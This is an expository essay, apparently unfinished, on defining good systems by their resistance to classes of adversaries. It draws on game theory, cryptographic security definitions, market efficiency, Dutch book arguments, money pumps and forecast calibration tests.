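# Defining competence as resistance to exploitation by a class of adversaries

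## What a definition by adversaries consists of

Several fields define a good system by its resistance to opponents. A bettor's beliefs count as coherent if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. An encryption scheme counts as secure if no eavesdropper with realistic computing power can learn anything from the traffic. Developers of AI systems hire people to attack a model before release, and treat it as safe enough if the attackers fail. Each definition specifies a set of opponents and what they may see and do, and requires that all of them fail. Computer scientists call such an opponent an adversary, a term that covers people, programs and strategies that exist only inside a proof.

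### The formula and the choices inside it

Let S be the system, A a class of adversaries, and G(a, S) the amount that adversary a gains when it meets S. Then

S is unexploitable by A up to ε if G(a, S) ≤ ε for every a in A.

The definition is strong mostly because it requires G to be small for every member of A. A thousand failed attacks show that G is small for a thousand members, but showing that it is small for the rest requires a proof or a good argument.

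To use the formula, somebody has to decide which adversaries belong to A. They are usually limited by computing power, knowledge, budget and permitted moves. The claim that a system is competent is stronger when A is larger. Every system qualifies if A is empty, but hardly any do when it contains every conceivable adversary.

An adversary's access to the system is separate from its membership in the class. The same attacker may see only the system's answers, or its past record, or its code, or its internal values while it runs. A system can resist an attacker at one level of access and still be exploitable by the same attacker at the next level.

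The definition also specifies what counts as a gain for the adversary, such as money, a won game, a correct guess about a secret, or a dangerous recipe obtained from a chatbot. This choice matters because an adversary can sometimes gain without the system having made any mistake.

Finally, the definition specifies whether the guarantee covers a single encounter, an average over many, or only the long run. If an adversary's total winnings after T rounds are √T units, then after a million rounds it has won 1,000 units, an average of 0.001 per round. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whether ε limits the total or the average.

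### Probabilities as prices

Many of these definitions use betting to let an adversary profit from an agent's bad beliefs. For example, an agent who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The agent's probability is therefore also the ticket's price in dollars. The adversary is a trader who picks a quantity q, positive to buy and negative to sell, and gains q(X − p), where p is the price and X is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. If rain follows only half of the days on which the agent's price is 70 cents, a trader who sells one ticket on each of those days makes 20 cents a day on average.

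Now suppose the trader has seen tomorrow's weather. If it will rain, the agent loses money to that trader at any price below $1, however sensible its belief was. So a definition in terms of bets has to restrict what traders know or tighten what counts as a win. One way to do the second is to count only a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens. A trader doesn't need to know the weather to make one.

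### A guard, a thief and the order of moves

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, is the standard tool for showing that an unexploitable strategy exists. For example, a guard can watch one of two buildings each night, and a thief can try to rob one. The guard loses whatever the thief gains.

| | Thief tries the vault | Thief tries the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the vault | 0 | 1 |
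| Guard at the shed | 3 | 0 |

The loss depends on who commits first. If the guard must choose a building permanently and the thief knows which, the guard's best choice is the vault, and the loss is 1 a night. If the thief must commit first and the guard knows the thief's choice, the loss is 0.

The gap between moving first and moving second disappears if both sides can choose at random. A guard who watches the vault with probability p loses an average of 3(1 − p) to a thief who tries the vault, and p to a thief who tries the shed. The two are equal at p = 3/4, where the guard loses 3/4 on average whatever the thief does. Similarly, a thief who tries the vault with probability 1/4 gains 3/4 on average whatever the guard does. By the minimax theorem, random choice closes the gap in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

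This is useful for definitions by adversaries because it is often easy to show that for each adversary, even one that randomizes, some reply limits its gain to at most ε. The theorem then guarantees a single randomized strategy that limits every adversary's gain to at most ε. This holds only if the adversary can't see the random outcome before choosing, so the thief may know that p is 3/4 but must not see how tonight's coin landed.

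The 3/4 mixture is unexploitable up to 3/4, but it does poorly against a predictable thief. If the thief tries the shed every night, the guard still loses 3/4 a night, when standing at the shed would lose nothing. Regret captures this failure by measuring how much worse an agent did over time than the best strategy in a comparison class, chosen with hindsight. If the comparison class is the two fixed posts, the guard's regret after T nights is the total actual loss minus the smaller of the total losses from always watching the vault and always watching the shed.

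A simple method keeps regret low. The guard gives each post a weight, shrinks it exponentially with the losses he would have suffered there so far, and picks each night's post at random in proportion to the weights. With N options and losses between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version keeps expected regret below √(T ln N / 2). In this game, where a loss can reach 3, the bound is about 177 units over 10,000 nights, or less than 0.02 a night. Since one of the two fixed posts always averages 3/4 or less, the learning guard does almost as well as the minimax mixture against the cleverest thief, without solving the game. Against the thief who only tries the shed, he loses almost nothing.

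But low regret guarantees little when every strategy in the comparison class does badly. If the thief alternates between vault and shed, guarding the same place every night loses 1/2 a night on average, so a guard who loses that much has no regret, even though one who noticed the alternation would lose nothing.

### Encryption, and what "efficient" means

Cryptography has the most developed definitions of this kind. Its adversaries are nearly always "efficient" algorithms, meaning that their running time is at most some polynomial in the size n of their input, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is not efficient. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a running time of 1.00000001ⁿ would be faster than n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in practice, but replies that the polynomial cutoff has matched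 practical feasibility often enough for the field to get comfortable with it. The cutoff also barely depends on the details of the machine, and an efficient program that calls another efficient program remains efficient. This last property matters because proofs about adversaries constantly involve building one adversary out of another.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gave the founding definition of secure encryption in these terms. The adversary passively taps the line and sees the encrypted text (the ciphertext). It also knows the encryption algorithm and how likely each message is. A scheme is semantically secure if anything this adversary can efficiently work out about the message from the ciphertext, it could also have worked out without the ciphertext. For example, an adversary who knows that a client sends "buy" half the time can guess "buy" and be right half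 the time, and seeing the ciphertext must not noticeably improve those odds.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that a simpler test suffices, and later authors mostly tell it as a game. The adversary receives the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and names two messages. A coin toss decides which of them gets encrypted. The adversary sees the ciphertext and guesses the coin. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, measure its success as

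advantage = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1,

which is exactly what the adversary would expect to win by staking $1 on its guess at even odds. Security means that every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of the security parameter k (roughly, the key length). All four choices are on the table: polynomial-time adversaries, access to the public key and one ciphertext, gain as advantage in a guess, and a single encounter averaged over the random choices.

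No scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can pass. Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, gives the example of a client whose order must be "buy IBM", "sell IBM" or "hold IBM". An eavesdropper can encrypt all three with the broker's public key and see which result matches the client's ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali therefore encrypt at random, one bit at a time. The receiver publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo n. For each bit, the sender picks a random x and transmits x² mod n for a 0 or yx² mod n for a 1. The receiver can recover the bit because anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares. An efficient adversary who could tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 could be used to efficiently solve a number-theoretic problem that Goldwasser and Micali assume to be hard.

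In the early 1980s Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao applied the same idea to randomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and it is good if no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. No generator could meet this definition if the tests had unlimited time. A generator that turns 100 bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so an adversary could list them all and almost never be fooled. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali let the adversary ask for a function's value at inputs of its own choosing. Their functions still look random to every efficient adversary, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

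### What wider access did to encryption

Besides eavesdropping, real attackers can send messages and observe the responses. Cryptographers model this by letting the adversary submit ciphertexts and see them decrypted. In the weaker version, the adversary must stop before it receives the ciphertext it is trying to break. This is called a "lunchtime attack", as if someone had used the machine while its owner was out. In the stronger, adaptive version, the adversary may continue afterwards and submit any ciphertext except the one it is trying to break.

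The scheme with squares fails the adaptive version. Multiplying an encryption of 0 by y gives a valid encryption of 1, and multiplying an encryption of 1 by y gives (yx)², a valid encryption of 0. So the adversary multiplies the target by y, asks for the decryption of this new ciphertext, and flips the answer. Its advantage rises from negligible to 1 with the same scheme. Shoup points out the same weakness in ElGamal encryption, which is also semantically secure under a standard assumption.

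This game is more realistic than it can look, because web servers were doing something close to decrypting messages for their enemies on request. Bleichenbacher (1998) noticed that a server that returns an error message when a decrypted text has the wrong format reveals one yes-or-no fact about that text. By sending altered copies of a target ciphertext and collecting the error messages, an attacker could recover the message. Shoup puts the number of queries needed at between 300,000 and two million per message. The attack worked on SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic.

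A guarantee against weaker access does not carry over to stronger access either. Bellare and colleagues compared six definitions, which combine two goals for the adversary (learning about a message, or altering it in a meaningful way) with three levels of access. They proved that secrecy under adaptive access implies the other five. For other pairs, they built counterexamples to show that one definition does not imply the other. One counterexample takes a scheme that is secret under lunchtime access and appends to each ciphertext an encryption of the same message with every bit flipped. The new scheme is still secret under lunchtime access, but anyone can swap the two halves of a ciphertext to produce an encryption of the flipped message without knowing either message.

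All these proofs are conditional. They show that an efficient adversary who breaks the scheme could also solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, and the belief could be wrong. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, no public-key scheme can meet the definition. That question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote that an AI solution would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. (A proof that P ≠ NP would endanger none of it.)

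Smaller discoveries can weaken particular schemes. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies announced in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some encryption in use, but don't pose an immediate and widespread threat. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If a secret must last twenty years, the relevant class of adversaries therefore includes people who intercept encrypted data today and attack it with the algorithms of the 2040s.

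### Markets that are efficient for some traders

Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit from forecasting them. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) proposes defining efficiency relative to certain resources, such as time or memory. A market is efficient with respect to those resources if no strategy that stays within them can make a profit. A hedge fund could then profit from a market that a day trader can't beat.

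Hasanhodzic and colleagues model a trader who remembers only the last m price changes and bets on the sign of the next one. Suppose prices move in cycles of three steps. The first two changes are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and the third is their product. A trader who remembers one change cannot predict the next one and gains zero on average. A trader who remembers two can predict every third change. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every m, so each extra unit of memory can turn an efficient market into an exploitable one.

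They also let trades move prices, in which case weak adversaries, by taking their profits, can leave more for strong ones. In one of their markets, a long-memory trader can gain 2 units per cycle, but gains 4 if a short-memory trader trades first. The early trades shrink one of two price jumps that used to be the same size, and the difference lets the long-memory trader work out which half of the cycle it is in. This is a toy model, with one good, no transaction costs and traders who act in turn.

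### Three questions for every case

A competent system can sometimes be exploitable. A guard who knows that the local thief only ever tries the shed should stand at the shed, even though a cleverer thief could then rob the vault every night. Whether this is a fault depends on which thieves are likely to come.

A system can be unexploitable without being competent. For example, if an encryption scheme ignores the message and transmits random noise, no adversary can learn anything about the message, even with unlimited computing power, but neither can the recipient. Cryptographers exclude such schemes by separately requiring that decryption return the original message. Other fields need a similar requirement, which is easy to forget.

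When Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor defined security under chosen-ciphertext attack in 1991, they also gave a scheme that provably had it. The scheme ran in polynomial time, but Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message with it would have produced gigabytes of ciphertext and taken trillions of operations. Seven years later, Cramer and Shoup (1998) presented a practical scheme with a proof in *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack*. Each of its ciphertexts includes a check that lets the receiver reject tampered copies, and the scheme needs roughly twice as much computation as ElGamal.

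## Dutch book arguments and coherent belief

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in 1926 that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He remarked in passing that anyone who broke those laws "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti turned the same idea into a theorem.

The adversary in a Dutch book argument is a bookmaker who sees the agent's probabilities and then looks for a combination of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. As Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent posts the odds, whereas at a racetrack the bookmaker does.

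### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, as language models sometimes do. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she had given 0.4 to each, he would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1, and she would again have lost 20 cents.

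Hájek sets out the general argument in four premises:

1. The agent's degrees of belief match the prices at which she would buy or sell bets.
2. If those prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.
3. If such a set exists, a bookmaker could inflict a loss on her, come what may.
4. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.

Probabilities over finitely many claims must satisfy three laws. Probabilities are never negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities. A different Dutch book exploits each violation. An agent who assigns "rain or no rain" a probability of only 0.9 will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then owe a dollar. If she assigns 0.3 to a win by the red horse, 0.2 to a win by the blue one, and 0.6 to a win by either, she will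 buy the "either" ticket for 60 cents and sell the two separate tickets for a total of 50 cents. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so she loses 10 cents.

This does not yet give her a reason to obey the laws of probability, because agents who obey them might be just as exposed. Hájek illustrates the problem with death, which comes to everyone whether or not they obey the laws. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently ruled this out in 1955 by proving the converse, that if an agent's betting prices obey the laws, no Dutch book exists at those prices.

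### A proof of both directions

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that gives the theorem and its converse together.

Number the propositions from 1 to n. A possible world is then a list w of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each proposition true in that world. The agent's probabilities form another list, c. The bookmaker chooses a list S of stakes, where Sᵢ is the number of $1 tickets the agent buys on proposition i, negative if she sells. She pays S·c (the sum of the products Sᵢcᵢ) and receives S·w, so her net gain is

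S · (w − c).

A Dutch book is a choice of S that makes this negative for every possible w.

A probability distribution assigns a weight to each possible world, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. So c is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the lists w. Geometrically, the coherent points form the smallest convex region that contains all the worlds.

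Suppose c is coherent. The average of S · (w − c) over the worlds, using the weights that produce c, is S · (c − c) = 0. Numbers whose weighted average is zero can't all be negative, so there is no Dutch book.

Now suppose c lies outside the region. Let c\* be the nearest point inside it, and let the bookmaker choose S = c − c\*. Every world lies either on the plane through c\* at right angles to S or on the side opposite c. So S · (w − c) ≤ −|c − c\*|² for every w, and the agent loses at least the square of her distance from coherence.

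With two claims, rain and no rain, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the region is the line segment between them. The point in the region nearest to the agent's beliefs, (0.6, 0.6), is (0.5, 0.5), so the stakes are 0.1 of a ticket on each claim. She pays 12 cents and gets back 10, losing 2 cents. At ten times those stakes, she loses 20 cents, as before.

The duality theorem of linear programming is the algebraic form of the same fact. Either some weights on the worlds produce c, or some stakes lose in every world, but not both.

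### A Dutch book against a plan

So far the agent has only had to avoid contradicting herself at any one moment. Most Bayesians also want her to change her beliefs by conditionalization. If she learns E and nothing more, her new probability for A should equal her old probability for A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E).

David Lewis devised a Dutch book to defend this rule, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. The bets appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the barometer falling overnight, and 0.8 to rain tomorrow given that it falls. Her probability for a fall followed by rain is then 0.4. But she plans to assign rain only 0.6 if the barometer does fall. In the evening the bookmaker sells her three tickets. If the barometer falls, he returns in the morning and buys a rain ticket from her at her new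 price.

| Bet | Barometer steady | Falls, then rain | Falls, then dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if it falls and rains; costs 40¢ | −40¢ | +60¢ | −40¢ |
| Pays 80¢ if it stays steady; costs 40¢ | +40¢ | −40¢ | −40¢ |
| Pays 20¢ if it falls; costs 10¢ | −10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Morning: she sells a $1 rain ticket for 60¢ | no bet | −40¢ | +60¢ |
| Total | −10¢ | −10¢ | −10¢ |

Each bet is fair by her own probabilities when she accepts it. The top two combine into an 80-cent bet on rain that is refunded if the barometer stays steady. Otherwise, the bookmaker buys that bet back for 60 cents. The 20-cent ticket shifts some of his profit to the case where the barometer stays steady. If she planned to overreact instead, he would reverse every bet.

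Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker has to know in the evening which way she will deviate, or he can't tell whether to buy or sell. If she has no plan and just wakes up at 0.6, he has no strategy that guarantees a profit. So Lewis's bets count against planning to update by some other rule, but they don't establish a duty to conditionalize. Brian Skyrms later showed that, conversely, an agent who conditionalizes is safe from books of this kind.

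### Who may be the bookmaker

Accounts of the argument often stipulate that the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. Hájek denies that this is necessary when all the bets happen at one time. A bookmaker who has seen tomorrow's weather can take money even from a coherent agent, but his bets aren't a Dutch book, because she would have won money if the weather had been different. To make a Dutch book, he has to choose bets that, given her prices, lose her money whatever the weather. He doesn't have to be clever or greedy, since he could choose such bets by chance.

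The bookmaker's knowledge matters much more when the bets are spread over time, because he can let later bets depend on what he has learned or remembered. W. J. Talbott gives the example of a diner who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it today. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she has spaghetti one night in ten, she will put the probability at 10%. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket now for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buy it back next year for 10 cents. She is certain to lose 89 cents, though her only failing is ordinary forgetting. Christopher Hitchcock argues that the loss is no evidence against her rationality, because the bookmaker still remembers the original bet and she doesn't.

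That explanation doesn't cover David Christensen's example of a drug that will make an agent confident that he can fly, without impairing his memory or other faculties. Now, he will sell a ticket that pays a dollar if he can fly for almost nothing. In an hour, he will buy one for nearly a dollar. The bookmaker needs no private information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachael Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those, like this one, that reveal that the agent doubts his own future beliefs. An agent who expects to take such a drug should doubt his future beliefs.

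A Dutch book argument also works only if the agent values a package of bets at the sum of the values she puts on them separately. People often don't value bets this way when the stakes are real money. Someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. The usual remedy is to state the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the agent values each result. Hájek replies that the standard way of defining utility relies on a theorem about rational preference that already yields the laws of probability, which makes the Dutch book argument redundant.

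The package must also be finite. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number without penalty, but she must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She does better to take each piece, whatever she decides about the rest, yet taking them all is a disaster. They conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

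The bookmaker has unlimited computing power, which makes this adversary very different from a cryptographer's. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value of a distant digit of pi that she has never calculated. If mathematical truths must have probability 1, she is incoherent. Someone who has calculated the digit can buy a ticket from her for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the digit has that value, and will collect the dollar in every possible world. It is hard to see what else she should have done, short of calculating the digit. One defence of the Dutch book argument is that the bets exist whether or not anyone can find them, and that their existence shows a flaw in her system of beliefs. Her system of beliefs may be flawed in this way, but that doesn't make her unreasonable.

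### Sleeping Beauty and the married couple

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows that a Dutch book argument can depend heavily on what the bookmaker knows. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that erases her memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" say she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, because she has learned nothing new about the coin, and "thirders" say 1/3.

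Hitchcock lets the bookmaker go through the experiment too, with the same drug, so that he never knows the day either. He offers Beauty a £15 bet on tails at even odds on Sunday, and a £10 bet on heads at even odds whenever the two of them wake. A halfer regards all of these as fair. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, tabulate her results:

| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
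|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | asleep | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

1/3 is the only waking probability that is safe against this bookmaker. But a bookmaker who knows what day it is can sell Beauty a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents on Sunday, buy it back on Monday at the thirder's price of 33 cents, and stay away on Tuesday. The thirder then loses 17 cents for certain. Hitchcock discounts this second book because it relies on information that Beauty lacks, so his case for 1/3 depends on excluding the bookmaker who knows the day.

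Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty should bet as if heads had probability 1/3, but they deny that she should believe it. Suppose you bet on heads after a fair toss, and unknown to everyone, the money is real if the coin landed tails and forged if it landed heads. You should refuse to bet on heads at any odds, since you can lose real money but win only forged money. Yet you have no reason to think that heads is less likely than tails. Beauty's Tuesday bet is similarly rigged, because it takes place only if she will lose it.

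Halfers can also avoid the Dutch book by adopting evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats her own choice as evidence about everything connected with it. If Beauty accepts a heads bet now, she has almost certainly accepted, or will accept, the same bet at any other waking. With heads at 1/2, she stands to win £10 or lose £20, so she declines, and Hitchcock's Dutch book fails. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists are certain to lose, whether they are halfers or thirders. Over two decades, philosophers have learned more from these bets about how bookmakers can exploit an agent than about what credence Beauty should have in heads.

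Christensen doubts that sure losses over time show anything wrong. He compares them with the losses of a married couple who share a bank account, an example that Miller (2022) retells in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*. Suppose the wife gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the husband gives it 0.4. A bookmaker buys a rain ticket from him for 40 cents and sells one to her for 60, so the account loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Nobody would conclude that either spouse is irrational, since two reasonable people can disagree. Christensen argues that one person's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday can differ in the same way.

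The comparison works well for the drug and the forgotten spaghetti but less well for Lewis's bets, where one person holds all the relevant attitudes on the same evening, namely her probability for rain given a fall and her plan to ignore it. Miller rejects any sharp line between the cases. He traces them all to what computer scientists call Byzantine failures, in which some part of a system reports a wrong value and the rest can't detect or correct it. He thinks agents without such failures can be ideally rational in a very strong sense, but that they aren't a standard for human beings.

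### Gains, refusals and inconsistency

Hájek objects that the agent who believes (0.6, 0.6) would also *sell* both tickets for $1.20 and pay out only $1. Every incoherent agent is open to a guaranteed gain like this, which Hájek calls a Czech book, and no coherent agent is, if they trade only at exactly their own prices. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

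He repairs the argument by noting that agents also accept bets they consider *better* than fair. A coherent agent who gives rain 0.5 will buy both tickets at 40 cents each and make a sure 20 cents. Everyone is therefore open to sure gains, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses. If a coherent agent expects no loss on any of the bets, she expects none on the total, whereas a total that is negative in every world must have a negative expected value.

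A less technical complaint is that the agent can simply decline to bet. Christensen (1996) reports the common objection that no clever bookmaker both knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet. Even if one did appear, an agent who foresaw the Dutch book could refuse the bets. As practical advice about money, then, the argument is weak, and it would be bad advice in a town where bookmakers offer only Czech books.

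Most defenders reply that the argument is about inconsistency rather than lost money. On Skyrms's reading of Ramsey, a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Consider an agent who assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. She values each ticket at $0.60 and the pair at $1.20. But exactly one ticket will pay, so the pair amounts to a certain dollar, which she values at $1. She therefore puts different prices on the same thing depending on how it is described.

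*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* uses an imaginary double to defend the inference from betting losses to faulty beliefs. For any incoherent agent, there could be another with exactly the same beliefs who cares only about money and does meet the bookmaker. This double loses money she could have kept. Since nothing is wrong with her desires, the fault must be in her beliefs, which the original agent shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a similar argument by Christensen on the ground that the loss comes from beliefs and preferences together, so it can't be blamed on the beliefs alone.

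The charge of inconsistency also fits some violations better than others. A person who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and gives it a probability of 0.9, needn't have put two prices on the same bet. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, tries to make the notion exact by borrowing a definition from logic. An agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability pass this test, but van Fraassen's argument that an agent must defer to her own future beliefs fails it. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization passes.

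### Accuracy without a bookmaker

Suppose someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. Christensen asked how plausible it is that this person's problem is fundamentally with their preferences. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for the laws of probability that doesn't rely on bets. He measures how far an agent's probabilities are from the truth, and shows that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world.

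The geometry of the Dutch book theorem already proves this for squared error, because the point c\* is nearer than c to every world. If it rains, the agent at (0.6, 0.6) has an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and an agent at (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.50. The figures are the same if it stays dry. The difference of 0.02 is also the amount the bookmaker won with stakes of 0.1.

Joyce's result depends on how error is measured. If error is the plain distance |truth − probability|, an agent that assigns probability a to rain and b to no rain has a total error of (1 − a) + b if it rains and a + (1 − b) if it doesn't. These always add up to 2, so no pair of probabilities does better than another in both cases, even when the other is incoherent. Joyce therefore has to argue that good measures resemble squared error in the relevant ways, which replaces the dispute about which bookmakers to admit with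 one about how to measure error. That is a substantial assumption, though it concerns accuracy, which seems the right subject.

### Money pumps

A parallel argument applies to preferences. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C and pays a trader one cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She has C again but is 3 cents poorer, and the trader can repeat this as often as he likes.

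She could foresee the whole cycle and refuse the first trade. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson answers this objection with pumps that work even on agents who look ahead and reason backwards from the final trade. He uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

The most disputed axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone might have no preference between a career in law and a career in music, and still have none if the law job came with an extra $100. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, the extra $100 would make her prefer law. If she starts with the law job and the $100, her preferences allow her to swap them for the music job, and later to swap music for the law job without the $100. If she makes both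 swaps, she ends up with the same job she started with and $100 less.

Elliott Thornley objected in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that she can avoid this and keep her incomplete preferences by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up law with the $100, she refuses law without it. Gustafsson's argument excludes this rule because it relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on options already gone.

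If a win for the trader means only that the agent ends up worse off than she could have been for certain, Thornley is right, and completeness doesn't follow from resistance to exploitation. Gustafsson's principle may still be good, but it needs its own defence, and an agent who ignores it loses no money to anyone as long as she remembers what she has turned down.

### The coherent dogmatist, and the cost of checking

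Someone who is certain that the Moon is made of cheese can be coherent. She will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Moon is cheese, but this doesn't expose her to a Dutch book, because she breaks even in the possible world where it is. Conditionalization doesn't correct her belief, since a probability of 1 stays at 1 after she learns anything she had considered possible. Anyone with a sample of moon rock can repeatedly sell her these tickets and keep the money, and the definition doesn't count any of these sales as a win for the adversary.

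In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard that she would fail. He counted it a fault to accept bets that can lose but can never do better than break even. To meet this standard, an agent can be certain only of logical truths. But an agent who conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E, so the standard conflicts with the rule that Lewis's bets support. It also does little to rule out dogmatism, because someone who gives the cheese theory a probability of 0.999999 can meet it.

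Coherence can also be very hard to check. With n basic claims there may be 2ⁿ possible worlds, which for 300 claims is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether given probabilities for a list of logical formulas fit any distribution is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers are quick to check. If probabilities for m formulas are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 worlds produces them, and that distribution serves as a short proof of coherence, but it can be hard to find. An agent who gives probability 1 to every formula in a list is coherent exactly when the formulas can all be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete.

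Unless P = NP, no efficient method can determine for every agent whether she is coherent. A bookmaker who has a winning set of stakes may likewise have no quick way to confirm that the agent loses in every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for a language that can express "all" and "some", no procedure can decide in general which sentences are logical truths. An agent with finite time therefore can't guarantee that she will withstand a bookmaker with unlimited time. One response, logical induction, limits the bookmaker's computing time as well.

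## Forecast tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

Someone can be coherent and still be certain that the Moon is made of cheese, because coherence doesn't depend on what actually happens. One remedy is to check her probabilities against events. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day every evening. A tester records each day as wet (1) or dry (0), and after T days he passes or fails her. The tester is the adversary, and he wins if the record gives him grounds to reject her forecasts. An uninformed forecaster can pass some of these tests, even though surviving a hard one seems to require knowing something about the weather.

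*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a tester who checks only that the average forecast is close to the fraction of wet days. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by forecasting 0 (dry) on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome. Her forecasts add up to the number of wet days, excluding the last day, so after T days her average forecast differs from the fraction of wet days by at most 1/T. If the weather alternates between 0 and 1 (wet), starting with 0, every forecast after the first is wrong, and she made each one with complete certainty. After 1,000 days, the difference is still at most 0.001.

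A forecaster can pass some tests without looking at the weather. Suppose she must name an upper limit for each day's temperature, and the tester checks that the temperature stays within the limit on 90% of days. She can pass by naming 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and minus 1,000 on the tenth. Her limits then hold on 90% of days, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Perdomo and Recht point out that achieving it this way has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty.

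### Cancelling past errors

The trick that passes these easy tests also passes much harder ones. Suppose the tester keeps many running totals, perhaps one for Mondays, one for days after rain and one for days when the forecast was near 0.7. Let F(x, p, y) be the list of amounts that a day adds to these totals, where x is whatever the forecaster knows beforehand (such as the day of the week), p is her forecast and y is the outcome. The forecaster wants every total to stay small relative to T.

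Before each forecast, she adds up the lists from all past days to get a vector Z. She then chooses p so that, for both possible outcomes y,

F(x, p, y) · Z ≤ 0.

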